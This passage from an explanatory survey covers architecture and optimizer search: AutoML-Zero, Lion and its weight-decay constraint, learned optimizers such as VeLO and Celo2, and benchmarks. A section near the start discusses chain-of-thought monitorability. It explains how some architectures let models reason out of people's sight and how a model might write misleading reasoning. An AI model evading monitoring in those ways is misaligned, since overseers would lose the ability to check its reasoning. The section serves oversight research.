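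Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only the prediction of text. The winning architecture had a much lower perplexity than CFDN on one of the two text collections (46.4 against 52.3), but it was worse at retrieval and common-sense reasoning. They ran only one search for each objective, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The differences are in the direction one would expect from Shu and colleagues' findings about cells.

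A stricter test would compare architectures at several sizes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose a public one. Contributors train a new design and a standard one at five computing budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fit a curve to each set of results:

L(C) = L∞ + α C^(−γ)

Here C is the computing budget, L is the prediction error, L∞ is the error that no budget would remove, and α and γ describe how quickly the rest shrinks. If one design beats another only at small budgets, their curves cross. The second phase is a longer run at 1 billion parameters, and designs are compared at the very end because rankings can reverse late in training. Contributors must also record failed trials, which would help readers judge how much of a winning score came from picking the luckiest of many candidates.

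### Architectures and written reasoning

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only how well the trained model performs, but a new architecture can also make the model harder to inspect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading AI companies, explains how. Language models often work through hard problems in writing before they answer. People or other programs can check this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It is an imperfect record, but transformers, the standard architecture, need it for long problems. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so a late result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text.

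A model whose architecture let it feed intermediate results back into itself without writing them as text would not need to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture if its reasoning can't be monitored, and explain their decision publicly if they release the model.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this concern into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. For a transformer with L layers, a text of T tokens and internal signals of D numbers each, it grows in proportion to

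L (log T + log D)

and for a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the upper bound grows in proportion to

(L + T) log D

With 32 layers, 131,072 tokens and signals of 2,048 numbers, the first expression is about 900 and the second about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. CFDN's recurrent memory alone does not put it in the second group, because the measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. CFDN's updates can run in parallel, so its depth may be much lower.

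Neither ASI-Arch's fitness formula nor the three measures used by Liu and colleagues include anything of this kind. If a candidate scored higher because its reasoning had moved out of the text, both searches would have favored it.

In September 2026, news reports said that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, running the signal through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique (Fortune, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and called the decline serious (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Architecture may be only part of the cause. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the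 model lifecycle?*, found that some architectural changes and better basic training on text both help models reason without writing.

A new architecture does not necessarily make a model less transparent. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that drafts and revises its text in several rounds, and concluded that the model kept most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning.

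Checking a candidate for this problem could take little compute. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training, from the architecture and the plans for training and using the model. Liu and colleagues' system already rejects any candidate whose training steps take at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's, and a search could set a similar limit on opaque serial depth. That limit would not catch a model that learns during training to write misleading reasoning, because the measure is designed to exclude most of what happens after the architecture is chosen.

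## Evolved programs: AutoML-Zero and Lion

Architecture searches usually leave training to an ordinary optimizer. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) had a computer evolve the whole algorithm from basic mathematical operations, including the form of the model and the procedure that trains it. Three of these Google researchers later joined a larger team that searched only for an optimizer and found Lion. Before anyone had shown what mathematical problem Lion solves, Google was using it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

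### Programs that started empty

An AutoML-Zero program has three parts. Setup fills in starting values, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn changes the stored numbers after the program receives the correct answer. Each line applies one operation to numbers, vectors or matrices in a small memory. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that people typically learn by high school. They left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

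The evaluator ran Predict and Learn in turn on training examples, then ran Predict alone on new ones and measured the error. The search started with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked about ten programs at random, copied the best one, usually with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The same kind of search produced AmoebaNet.

Working programs are very rare in this space. Even for linear regression, with only the necessary operations allowed, random search found about one acceptable program in ten million. On nonlinear data, random search found none, but evolution still succeeded. In the architecture searches that Li and Talwalkar examined, by contrast, random search came close to the best methods.

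For the first nonlinear tasks, a small two-layer neural network with random weights supplied the correct answers. When the score came from a single task, the evolved program contained the network's formula with its weights written in as constants. That trick fails if every task has different weights. With 100 tasks, the search produced code that learns the weights:

W ← W + α e (v ⊙ s) xᵀ

v ← v + α e s

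Here x is the input, W and v are the weights of the first and second layers, e is the prediction error and α is the learning rate. The vector s has a 1 for each active unit in the first layer and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first line is exactly the gradient descent step for squared error. The second is an approximation, because it uses only whether each unit is active, not how strongly. The researchers had made the search easier by fixing the program's length and allowing only operations that appear in such a network.

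They then dropped most of these restrictions and switched to photographs. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 categories apart, with the images compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program was more accurate than a two-layer network trained by gradient descent when both were compared on pairs of categories not used in the search. After the researchers retuned its constants for full-size images, the best program classified 84.1% of them correctly. The two-layer network classified 82.2% correctly, after tuning that used as much computing as finding and tuning the evolved program. The evolved program was also more accurate than the network on three other image collections.

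### Explaining evolved code by removing it

The winning program had 26 lines. An automatic analysis found that nine of them had no effect on its predictions. Real and colleagues then picked out six passages that looked interesting and removed them one at a time, each time retuning the constants and measuring the loss of accuracy. These tests, called ablations, are similar to disabling a gene to find out what it does.

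| Evolved technique | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting with the accumulated weights from all training steps | 4.11% |
| Multiplying two versions of the input together | 1.46% |
| Scaling every gradient to length one | 1.20% |
| Adding random noise to the input | 0.16% |

The other two passages made no significant difference, so the researchers deleted them. They also inserted the four useful ones into simpler algorithms, where they helped too.

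The technique at the top of the table is close to an old one, averaging a model's weights during training. The evolved version sums the weights instead, which leads to the same classifications. It also depends on the order in which the evaluator runs the program. Predict ends by swapping in the accumulated weights, and Learn begins by swapping them out again, so they take effect only in the final test, when Learn no longer runs.

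The ablations measured how much each line contributed, but researchers explained the lines mostly by recognising techniques they already knew. Even for the noise, they only suspected that it stops the program from fitting its training examples too closely.

In further searches, they started from the evolved neural network and varied the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches added noise inside the network, while none of 30 did so with 800 examples. With 10 passes through the data, all 30 searches made the learning rate shrink during training, compared with 3 of 30 when there were 100 passes. A machine learning researcher might have made either change by hand. It is harder to make sense of what happened when the task had ten categories instead of two. In 24 of 30 searches, the program calculated its learning rate from its own weights:

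α = sin( |mean(W)| )

None of the 30 searches with two categories did this. Real and colleagues write that "we do not know the reason". The line turned up in 24 separate searches, so it very probably helps on those tasks, but nobody can say on which other tasks it would stop helping.

That is a practical problem because some evolved lines work only by coincidence. Several programs set the learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to be a good value on the search tasks. The vector's length was different on images with more dimensions, and accuracy could drop dramatically. Thompson's circuit similarly depended on the temperature of his laboratory, but the dependence in these programs was visible in the code. The researchers found such lines by reading the programs and replaced each one with a tunable constant, which restored performance.

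### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues found Lion by searching for a much smaller kind of program. Each candidate receives a weight w, its gradient g, the learning rate and two stored variables, m and v, and returns a change to the weight. The search started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, a common version of Adam that shrinks the weights (weight decay) separately from the gradient step.

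The search could combine 45 mathematical functions (an appendix lists 43). Good programs were rare here too. The best of more than two million randomly sampled programs was much worse than AdamW. Evolution clearly beat a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even though that search had four times as much computing power.

Each search ran on 100 of Google's TPU chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Many of them did the same calculation with different code. By the end, about 89% of new programs matched one that already had a score, so the search reused that score. In total, it evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000 programs.

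About 70% of the statements in the programs were redundant by then. Chen and colleagues allowed this on purpose. A mutation changes only one statement, so an improvement that needs several changes has to pass through versions in which some statements do nothing yet.

### Simplifying the program

The raw program behind Lion had 21 statements, which automatic cleaning reduced to 12. In the table below, interp(x, y, a) means (1 − a)x + ay.

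| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `g = clip(g, lr)` | shrinks the gradient if its overall length exceeds lr |
| `g = arcsin(g)` | barely changes small numbers |
| `m = interp(g, v, 0.899)` | mixes the new gradient with the stored average v |
| `m2 = m * m` | squares the mixture |
| `v = interp(g, m, 1.109)` | updates the stored average |
| `abs_m = sqrt(m2)` | gives the mixture without its sign |
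| `update = m / abs_m` | leaves only the sign, +1 or −1 |
| `wd = w * 0.4602` | calculates the weight decay |
| `update = update + wd` | adds it |
| `lr = lr * 0.0002` | sets the size of the step |
| `m = cosh(update)` | has no effect |
| `update = update * lr` | scales the whole step |

Dividing a number by the square root of its square gives its sign. If m is −3, the result is −3/√9 = −1. The list of functions included one that returns the sign directly, but the evolved program computed it in three statements. This is probably because the program evolved from AdamW, which already divides a running average by a square root, so a few mutations would have been enough.

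The cosh line has no effect because the next step overwrites m before it is used. The automatic cleaning missed it, presumably because m is one of the program's outputs. Clip and arcsin do change the numbers, but the team removed them after seeing no loss of quality without them.

The two interpolations need some algebra. Substituting the first into the second gives

v_new = −0.109g + 1.109(0.101g + 0.899v) ≈ 0.003g + 0.997v

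so v is simply a running average of gradients, with a weight of about 0.997 on the past. With the unrounded constants of the raw program, the weight is about 0.998. Chen and colleagues describe it as roughly 0.99 and made that the default. The change is bigger than it looks, because an average with weight 0.99 covers roughly the last 100 steps, while one with 0.997 covers about 330. Lion is therefore an edited version of what the search found, and the published tests apply to the edited version.

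With the stored average renamed m, all of Lion fits in three lines:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ ← θ − α [ sign(c) + λθ ]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where θ is a weight and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

Take two weights with gradients g = (0.5, −0.002) and running averages m = (−0.02, 0.001). The mixtures are

c₁ = 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.032

c₂ = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (−0.002) = 0.0007

Both are positive, so Lion lowers both weights by α, apart from the decay, even though the first gradient is 250 times as large as the second. The second weight moves opposite to the direction its current gradient alone would give, because the running average outweighs that gradient. Adam moves a weight less when its recent gradients have conflicting signs, whereas Lion moves it by the full α however close c is to zero.

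Earlier hand-designed optimizers, such as signSGD, also used only the sign. Lion's novelty is its use of two averages, a short one for choosing the direction and a long one for memory. Chen and colleagues tested versions with a single average on a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. These versions reached 79.5% or 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on the average's weight, compared with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW. PowerSign and AddSign, the simpler rules from the search by Bello and colleagues, reached 79.0% and 78.5%.

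Lion also stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. This reduced the number of chips needed for one vision transformer from 16 to 8. An engineer short of memory could reasonably choose Lion even if it were only as accurate as AdamW.

### Meta-overfitting and the funnel

The searches scored programs on very small proxy tasks. The one for images trained a three-layer transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Chen and colleagues tested programs from different stages of a search on a task about 500 times larger to find out whether the improvements carried over.

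At first, performance improved on both tasks. After a certain point, it kept improving on the small task but got worse on the large one. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. It resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but does worse on new ones.

The paper plots two searches, one in which performance on the large task peaked about 15% of the way through and another in which it peaked at about 90%, and at a better level. Of 50 searches, half peaked early, and a long tail peaked much later. Those that peaked later tended to produce programs that generalised better. The search's own score doesn't show any of this, because it keeps rising either way.

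The team's main remedy was to test programs on larger and larger tasks. Programs that did well on the proxy went on to a task ten times as large, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times as large as the proxy. This saved compute by removing poor programs before the larger tests. The researchers also simplified the surviving programs, on the intuition that simpler programs are more likely to generalise.

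The funnel tests were used in choosing Lion, so they can't also serve as held-out tasks, and Lion's scores on them may be partly luck. Results on other kinds of task are better evidence. Image generation, for example, was new to Lion, while ImageNet was only partly new.

Using less training data in the proxy also made the search more likely to produce optimizers with better regularisation, meaning the trained models fitted their examples less closely. One of these optimizers adjusted the weight decay at each step according to how the weights and gradients lined up. Shorter searches mostly produced simple variants of AdamW.

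### Where Lion won and where its lead vanished

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with a memory-saving relative called Adafactor, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each.

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| The same with heavily altered training images | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) | 76.3% | 76.5% |
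| ImageNet accuracy, model trained to match images with captions | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Image generation, FID score (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 7.5-billion-parameter language model, average of 21 comprehension tests | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The 88.3% result beat the previous record by two percentage points. In image generation, Lion matched AdamW's final quality in less than half the steps. It also reduced the compute needed to train vision transformers on a large internal Google photo collection by up to 80%.

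Lion's lead nearly disappeared on ResNets, and it shrank when the training images were heavily altered, a common way to get more use out of a data set. Lion did not clearly improve a text-to-image base model or the perplexity of the largest language models tested, which had 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters. Those language models did slightly better with Lion on tests of comprehension and text generation, but Chen and colleagues say perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure. They also point out that Lion's advantage was smallest where the data were massive and of high quality. Leading language models are trained on such data, and training them is where a faster optimizer would save the most money.

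Batch size also affects how Lion compares with AdamW. The vision transformer did best with 256 images per step under AdamW and 4,096 under Lion. With batches smaller than 64, Lion is probably no better than AdamW.

The team's explanation was that taking the sign adds noise, which acts as regularisation. They note that the vision transformer had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW (0.75 against 0.61) but did better on new images. Small random changes to its weights also harmed its performance less. The idea fits the pattern of results, because regularisation should help less when the data are plentiful or the images already altered. But these observations about the finished models don't establish that the sign caused the difference.

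In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) offers another argument for the sign. A small search on a single graphics processor produced the update

0.73 sign(g) + 3.63 m/√v

which adds a sign term to an Adam step. Marfinetz treats this as convergent evidence that sign-based updates work. It is weak evidence, since the sign of the gradient was one of only seven ingredients on offer. The result also comes from one search with training runs of 500 steps, and the paper doesn't compare the new optimizer with Lion.

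### The limit that weight decay sets

In late 2023, a separate group at the University of Texas at Austin worked out what Lion does in general. Until then, nobody could say whether it was a sound method for arbitrary problems or just one that had done well on a long list of tests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion minimises the loss subject to a limit on every weight:

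minimise L(θ), with |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every i

The strength of the weight decay alone determines the limit. If λ is 10, every weight ends up between −0.1 and 0.1.

Rewriting Lion's step makes the reason easier to see:

θ_new = (1 − αλ) θ + αλ · ( −sign(c)/λ )

Every coordinate of the last bracket is either 1/λ or −1/λ, so the bracket is a corner of the box that the limit describes. Each step therefore moves the weights a small fraction αλ of the way towards a corner. Weights inside the box can't leave it, and if they start outside, their distance from it shrinks by the same fraction at every step. *LionMuon* (2026), which proposes a new optimizer, identifies this as a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for problems with constraints.

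It remained to show that the weights settle somewhere sensible within the box. The loss alone is no help in the proof, because the running average can carry the weights uphill for a while. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a different quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that never rises. Inside the box it is

H = L(θ) + k Σᵢ ( |mᵢ| + λθᵢmᵢ )

where k is a constant that isn't negative. Since λθᵢ lies between −1 and 1, no term in the sum can be negative, and all of them vanish when m is zero. The group proved that H keeps falling until the weights reach a stationary point, where no small permitted change would lower the loss to first order. This proof treats the steps as infinitely small, and a separate analysis covers steps of ordinary size.

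They illustrated the result with the loss (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂², which is lowest at (1.5, 0). With λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum. With λ = 1.5 the limit is 0.67, and the lowest loss it can reach is 0.69, at (0.67, 0). They also trained a small ResNet with λ = 10, and its weights were all within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

The benchmarks had shown that Lion usually needs stronger weight decay than AdamW, but not what the decay was for. In SGD, weight decay has the same effect as a penalty on large weights, which pulls on every weight constantly. In Lion, it sets a hard limit on the size of the weights. When the limit leaves room for the best weights, decay only speeds up early training, but a tighter limit raises the final loss. In the group's CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss began to rise once the decay coefficient λ passed about 0.56.

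The theory also helps interpret the settings in the original Lion paper. For a vision transformer trained on heavily altered images, the Lion team used λ = 10, which sets a tight limit of 0.1 on the size of each weight. For the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, they used λ = 0.01, which puts the limit at 100. That run had about 100,000 steps of at most 0.0001 each, so no weight could have grown by more than about 10, and the limit can't have had any effect.

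*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) covers cases like this, in which the weights never reach the edge of the box. It proves that Lion then approaches a stationary point at the same rate as SGD. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves a similar rate and notes that it matches the known lower bound for methods that use noisy gradients. These guarantees are useful against hidden failure, but they show no advantage over SGD, so they can't explain why Lion trained some models faster than AdamW.

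Other researchers have built on the theory in ways that Lion's test scores alone would not have allowed. The proof by Chen, Liu and colleagues still works if certain other functions replace the sign, each with its own constraint or penalty. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies this to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, and finds that the constraint limits how much the matrix can stretch a signal. *LionMuon* alternates between Lion and Muon steps and uses their different limits in its analysis. The theory also showed that Lion and AdamW effectively minimise an altered loss that depends on λ, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) looks for a form of decay that avoids this drawback but keeps the benefits.

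### Lion against well-tuned competitors

Early tests of Lion on language models gave conflicting results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that the Lion team reported favourable results, while the team behind Sophia, another optimizer, found Lion slightly worse than AdamW and Sophia better than both. The paper suggests that researchers may tune their own optimizer more successfully because they know it best.

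Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tried to remove this advantage. They compared eleven optimizers on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the results. In a setup that many earlier papers had used as their baseline, tuning the learning rate alone made training with AdamW up to twice as fast. Papers introducing several optimizers had claimed speedups of about that size.

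After equal tuning, Lion performed about as well as AdamW, as did the other optimizers that update each weight separately, whose average speedup was below 1.2. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so giving both the same value, as many studies do, would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion benefits from larger batches, as the Lion team had reported.

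The fastest optimizers in the study by Wen and colleagues, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply gradients by matrices. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared SOAP, Muon and AdamW on models with several billion parameters, and AdamW still consistently came last.

The search that produced Lion could not have found these optimizers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of functions lacked the operations needed to build advanced methods of this type, such as Shampoo. A longer search would not have added those operations, and a stricter funnel could only have filtered the programs that the search generated.

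## Optimizers that are themselves neural networks

Researchers can make the optimizer a neural network and train it to train other networks, which removes the need for a list of functions like the one that limited the search behind Lion. This learned optimizer has no lines of code to simplify or delete. In 2020 a group at Google worked out much of what four small learned optimizers were doing. Two years later another Google team trained a far larger one, VeLO, which nobody appears to have analyzed in the same way.

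### A network in place of the formula

An optimizer that handles one weight at a time needs a memory and a way of turning that memory into a step. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, write this as

h ← F(h, g)

x ← x + w · h

where x is the weight being trained, g is its gradient, h is the optimizer's memory for that weight (the hidden state), and w is a fixed set of numbers that converts the memory into a step. In momentum, one of the oldest hand-designed methods, h is a single number, F(h, g) is βh + g, and w is minus the learning rate. In a learned optimizer, h is a long list of numbers and F is a recurrent neural network. Each weight has its own h, but all weights share the same F and w, so the optimizer can train a network of any size.

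Meta-training sets the numbers inside F and w. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started with an untrained F, used it to train a small model for 200 steps, and took the model's average loss over those steps as the score. They then worked backwards through all 200 steps to calculate how a small change to each number in F and w would have altered the score, and used Adam to adjust the numbers accordingly. They did this 5,000 times, averaging over 32 training runs each time, which took a few hours on one TPU core. The resulting optimizers went on to outperform Adam.

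The group meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks:

- fitting random linear regression problems
- finding the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², which lies in a curved valley
- separating two interlocking crescents of points with a network of 8,577 parameters
- classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with a network of 82,250 parameters

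The baselines were momentum, Adam and RMSProp, which divides each step by a running average of the gradient's size. Each used the best of 2,500 settings for each task. The learned optimizers had the lowest loss, averaged over the whole run, on all four tasks. That average favours a fast start, and on linear regression momentum kept reducing the loss late in the run.

### Reading momentum from eigenvalues

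To find out how the optimizers worked, the group first froze the hidden state, fed in gradients of different sizes and plotted the resulting steps. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. Readers can compare a learned optimizer's plot with these even if they can't interpret its hidden state.

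The second method treats the optimizer as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that moves a point (here, the hidden state) from one position to the next. A fixed point h* is a position that the rule leaves alone, so that F(h*, g*) = h* for some constant gradient g*. The group found approximate fixed points numerically, by searching for states that F barely moved. Close to a fixed point with g* = 0, a linear formula approximates F well:

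F(h, g) ≈ h* + J (h − h*) + b g

The matrix J describes how a small change in the current state affects the next one, and b describes the effect of the gradient. Written in terms of the eigenvectors of J (directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks), the formula separates into independent equations, one for each direction j:

vⱼ ← βⱼ vⱼ + αⱼ g + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the momentum rule. The eigenvalue βⱼ determines how long a gradient in that direction affects the updates, because the gradient's influence is multiplied by βⱼ at every step. After ten steps, about 35% of the influence is left if βⱼ is 0.9, and about 90% if it is 0.99. Near a fixed point, a network with N hidden units therefore behaves like momentum with N timescales, each with its own learning rate αⱼ.

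The approximation is useful only if the optimizer spends time near fixed points, and the group found that it does. On the first three tasks, the hidden states of all weights converged to a single fixed point, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for the momentum. The MNIST optimizer converged to a line of fixed points instead and seemed to use several timescales at once.

The best evidence comes from a regression optimizer at an earlier stage of meta-training, when it performed exactly as well as momentum. One eigenvalue was clearly separate from the rest. Its timescale and learning rate matched the best momentum settings for that task, which the group could also derive mathematically. When the group kept only the direction associated with that eigenvalue, it behaved almost exactly like the whole network. With more meta-training, the network outperformed momentum.

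### The other mechanisms

Large gradients can throw a model far off course, so people often cap them, a technique called gradient clipping. The learned optimizers did something similar. Plots of their updates against the gradient were straight in the middle and flattened out for large gradients. Nearly all the gradients that came up on linear regression fell in the straight part, while some on the Rosenbrock function were large enough to reach the flat part. On MNIST, the plot sloped back beyond a certain point. Several optimizers that started from different random numbers showed the same backward slope, and the group called its purpose, if it has one, a mystery.

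Two of the optimizers, for regression and MNIST, had learned a schedule for the learning rate. The group showed this by feeding in a gradient of zero at every step. The hidden state still moved towards a fixed point, but in directions orthogonal to w, so the weights did not change. Along this path, the slope of the plot first rose and then fell, like the warm-up and decay that people often build into hand-designed optimizers.

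All four optimizers also lowered their learning rate after large gradients, as RMSProp does, but by a different mechanism. When the group held the gradient at a constant nonzero value, the fixed point moved. Across a range of values, the fixed points of the first three optimizers formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulls the hidden state towards one end of the curve, where the slope is shallow and steps are less sensitive to the gradient. As the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate rises again. The lowest learning rate on the curve was close to the best fixed rate for momentum. The group suggests that momentum always has to use a cautious rate in case of a large gradient, whereas the learned optimizer can speed up when gradients are small, which would partly explain why it performs better.

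The MNIST optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers of the network, and much lower ones for biases (constants added to a neuron's input) than for other weights. Biases had larger gradients, which may be how the optimizer distinguished them, but the group stresses that this is only a correlation.

Some of these explanations are better supported than others. For momentum, the group replaced the network with the proposed mechanism and got the same behaviour. For the others, they showed that the network does something that appears useful, but they did not remove that behaviour and measure how much performance dropped, a test Real and colleagues did run on their evolved program. They also write that "we still lack a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. The optimizers were small, ran for only 200 steps and were tested only on the kind of task they had trained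 on.

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, came closer to testing a behaviour by removing it. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it leaves the output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradients keep an exact balance between the two groups of weights. Learned optimizers, like Lion, took steps that broke this balance, and by much more than Adam or SGD. The largest violations nearly always coincided with the rapid fall in loss at the start of training. When Sobotka and colleagues penalised violations during meta-training, the resulting optimizers performed far worse. The freedom to break the balance therefore seems to matter, although the penalty may also have suppressed other useful behaviour.

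### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) presents a single optimizer designed to train almost any network without tuning. For each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, a recurrent network with 512 hidden units receives summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the parameters of a tiny network, with four units in each of its two hidden layers, which calculates the step for every weight in the block. This limits the computation because only the tiny network has to run for each weight.

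Meta-training took about four weeks on thousands of TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks were randomly generated combinations of data, architecture and loss, and included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. The team scored the optimizer by the model's loss at the end of training. Computing gradients backwards through a long training run gives unstable results, so the team used evolution strategies. This method makes small random changes to the optimizer, trains a model to completion with each version, and shifts the optimizer towards the changes that helped.

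On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 settings for NAdamW, a more flexible relative of Adam. But these tasks were similar to those in meta-training, and each took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

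Metz and colleagues also looked for tasks on which VeLO would fail, and found several kinds:

- **Large models.** VeLO fell behind Adam on a vision transformer with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse at every step than an untuned competitor using a quarter as much data per step.
- **Long runs.** On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 or more it was worse than the baseline, and worse than its own shorter runs.
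- **Continued training.** The user must tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will have. Continuing past that number often made the loss drift upwards, and restarting VeLO on a partly trained model made it jump.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In one of two setups for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot learned only to stand still.

Because meta-training rewarded only the final loss, the loss in a healthy run may level off or even rise partway through, then drop sharply just before the end. An engineer who stopped a run whenever the loss rose would sometimes stop a good one.

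### An independent test of VeLO

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four MLCommons tasks: predicting clicks on ads, reconstructing medical scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting properties of molecules. For each task, they set the target at the best typical result after 75% of the allowed time, then measured how long each optimizer took to reach it. An optimizer that was fastest on all four tasks would score 1, and one that never reached a target in time would score 0.

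| Optimizer | Speed on training data | Speed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to finish at 75% of the time | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| SGD with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO reached only one of the four training targets in time, although its meta-training had aimed at low training loss. Its results on new data were much better. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of the tasks are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new data. On ImageNet, for instance, VeLO ended with more than twice Adam's training loss (0.105 against 0.047) but the lowest loss on new images (1.50, against 1.63 for the runner-up). That is a good result for someone who wants an image classifier, though VeLO's designers didn't intend the looser fit that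 may explain it.

They also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to supply one input, the number of training steps. When this was set to fill the whole time limit, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not the one for advertisements. With 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

The test's target, set at 75% of the time, favored Adam, whose default schedule finished early, over VeLO, which makes much of its progress near the end. However, the version of VeLO set to finish early had the same advantage and did no better on training data. The test also covered only four tasks. The results don't overturn VeLO's lead on the 83 small tasks, but they make it hard to believe that the lead carries over to tasks in general.

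### Smaller learned optimizers since 2025

Later researchers have mostly tried to make learned optimizers generalise better with much less meta-training. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reports that an optimizer meta-trained for 24 GPU-hours beat tuned optimizers on tasks unlike those in its meta-training. But Celo did not work as well on large models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to Celo learning the step-size schedule along with the update rule.

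Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as the models in its meta-training, and did better than both AdamW and VeLO. VeLO had failed at roughly this model size, so generalisation has clearly improved. Celo2 also stayed stable for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, 25 times the longest run in its meta-training.

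Part of the improvement came from reducing the network's role. With Celo2, a person chooses the step size and its schedule, as with Adam, and AdamW updates biases and similar parameters. For the weight matrices, a fixed procedure borrowed from Muon evens out the network's proposed step across directions, and another sets the step's overall size. In one comparison, Moudgil and colleagues made the input to the Muon procedure the only difference between the two optimizers. Celo2 used the learned network's output, Muon used ordinary momentum, and they performed about equally well. A version of Celo2 without the borrowed parts was stable on a 124-million-parameter language model, but less effective.

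*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for meta-training optimizers to handle long runs. Meta-training normally restarts every model from scratch, so the optimizer is trained mostly on early steps. ELO saves the model at its lowest loss, after which training stalled or went wrong, and often resumes from there. Used alone, this made meta-training unstable, so the optimizer first learns to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually switches to reducing the loss in its own way.

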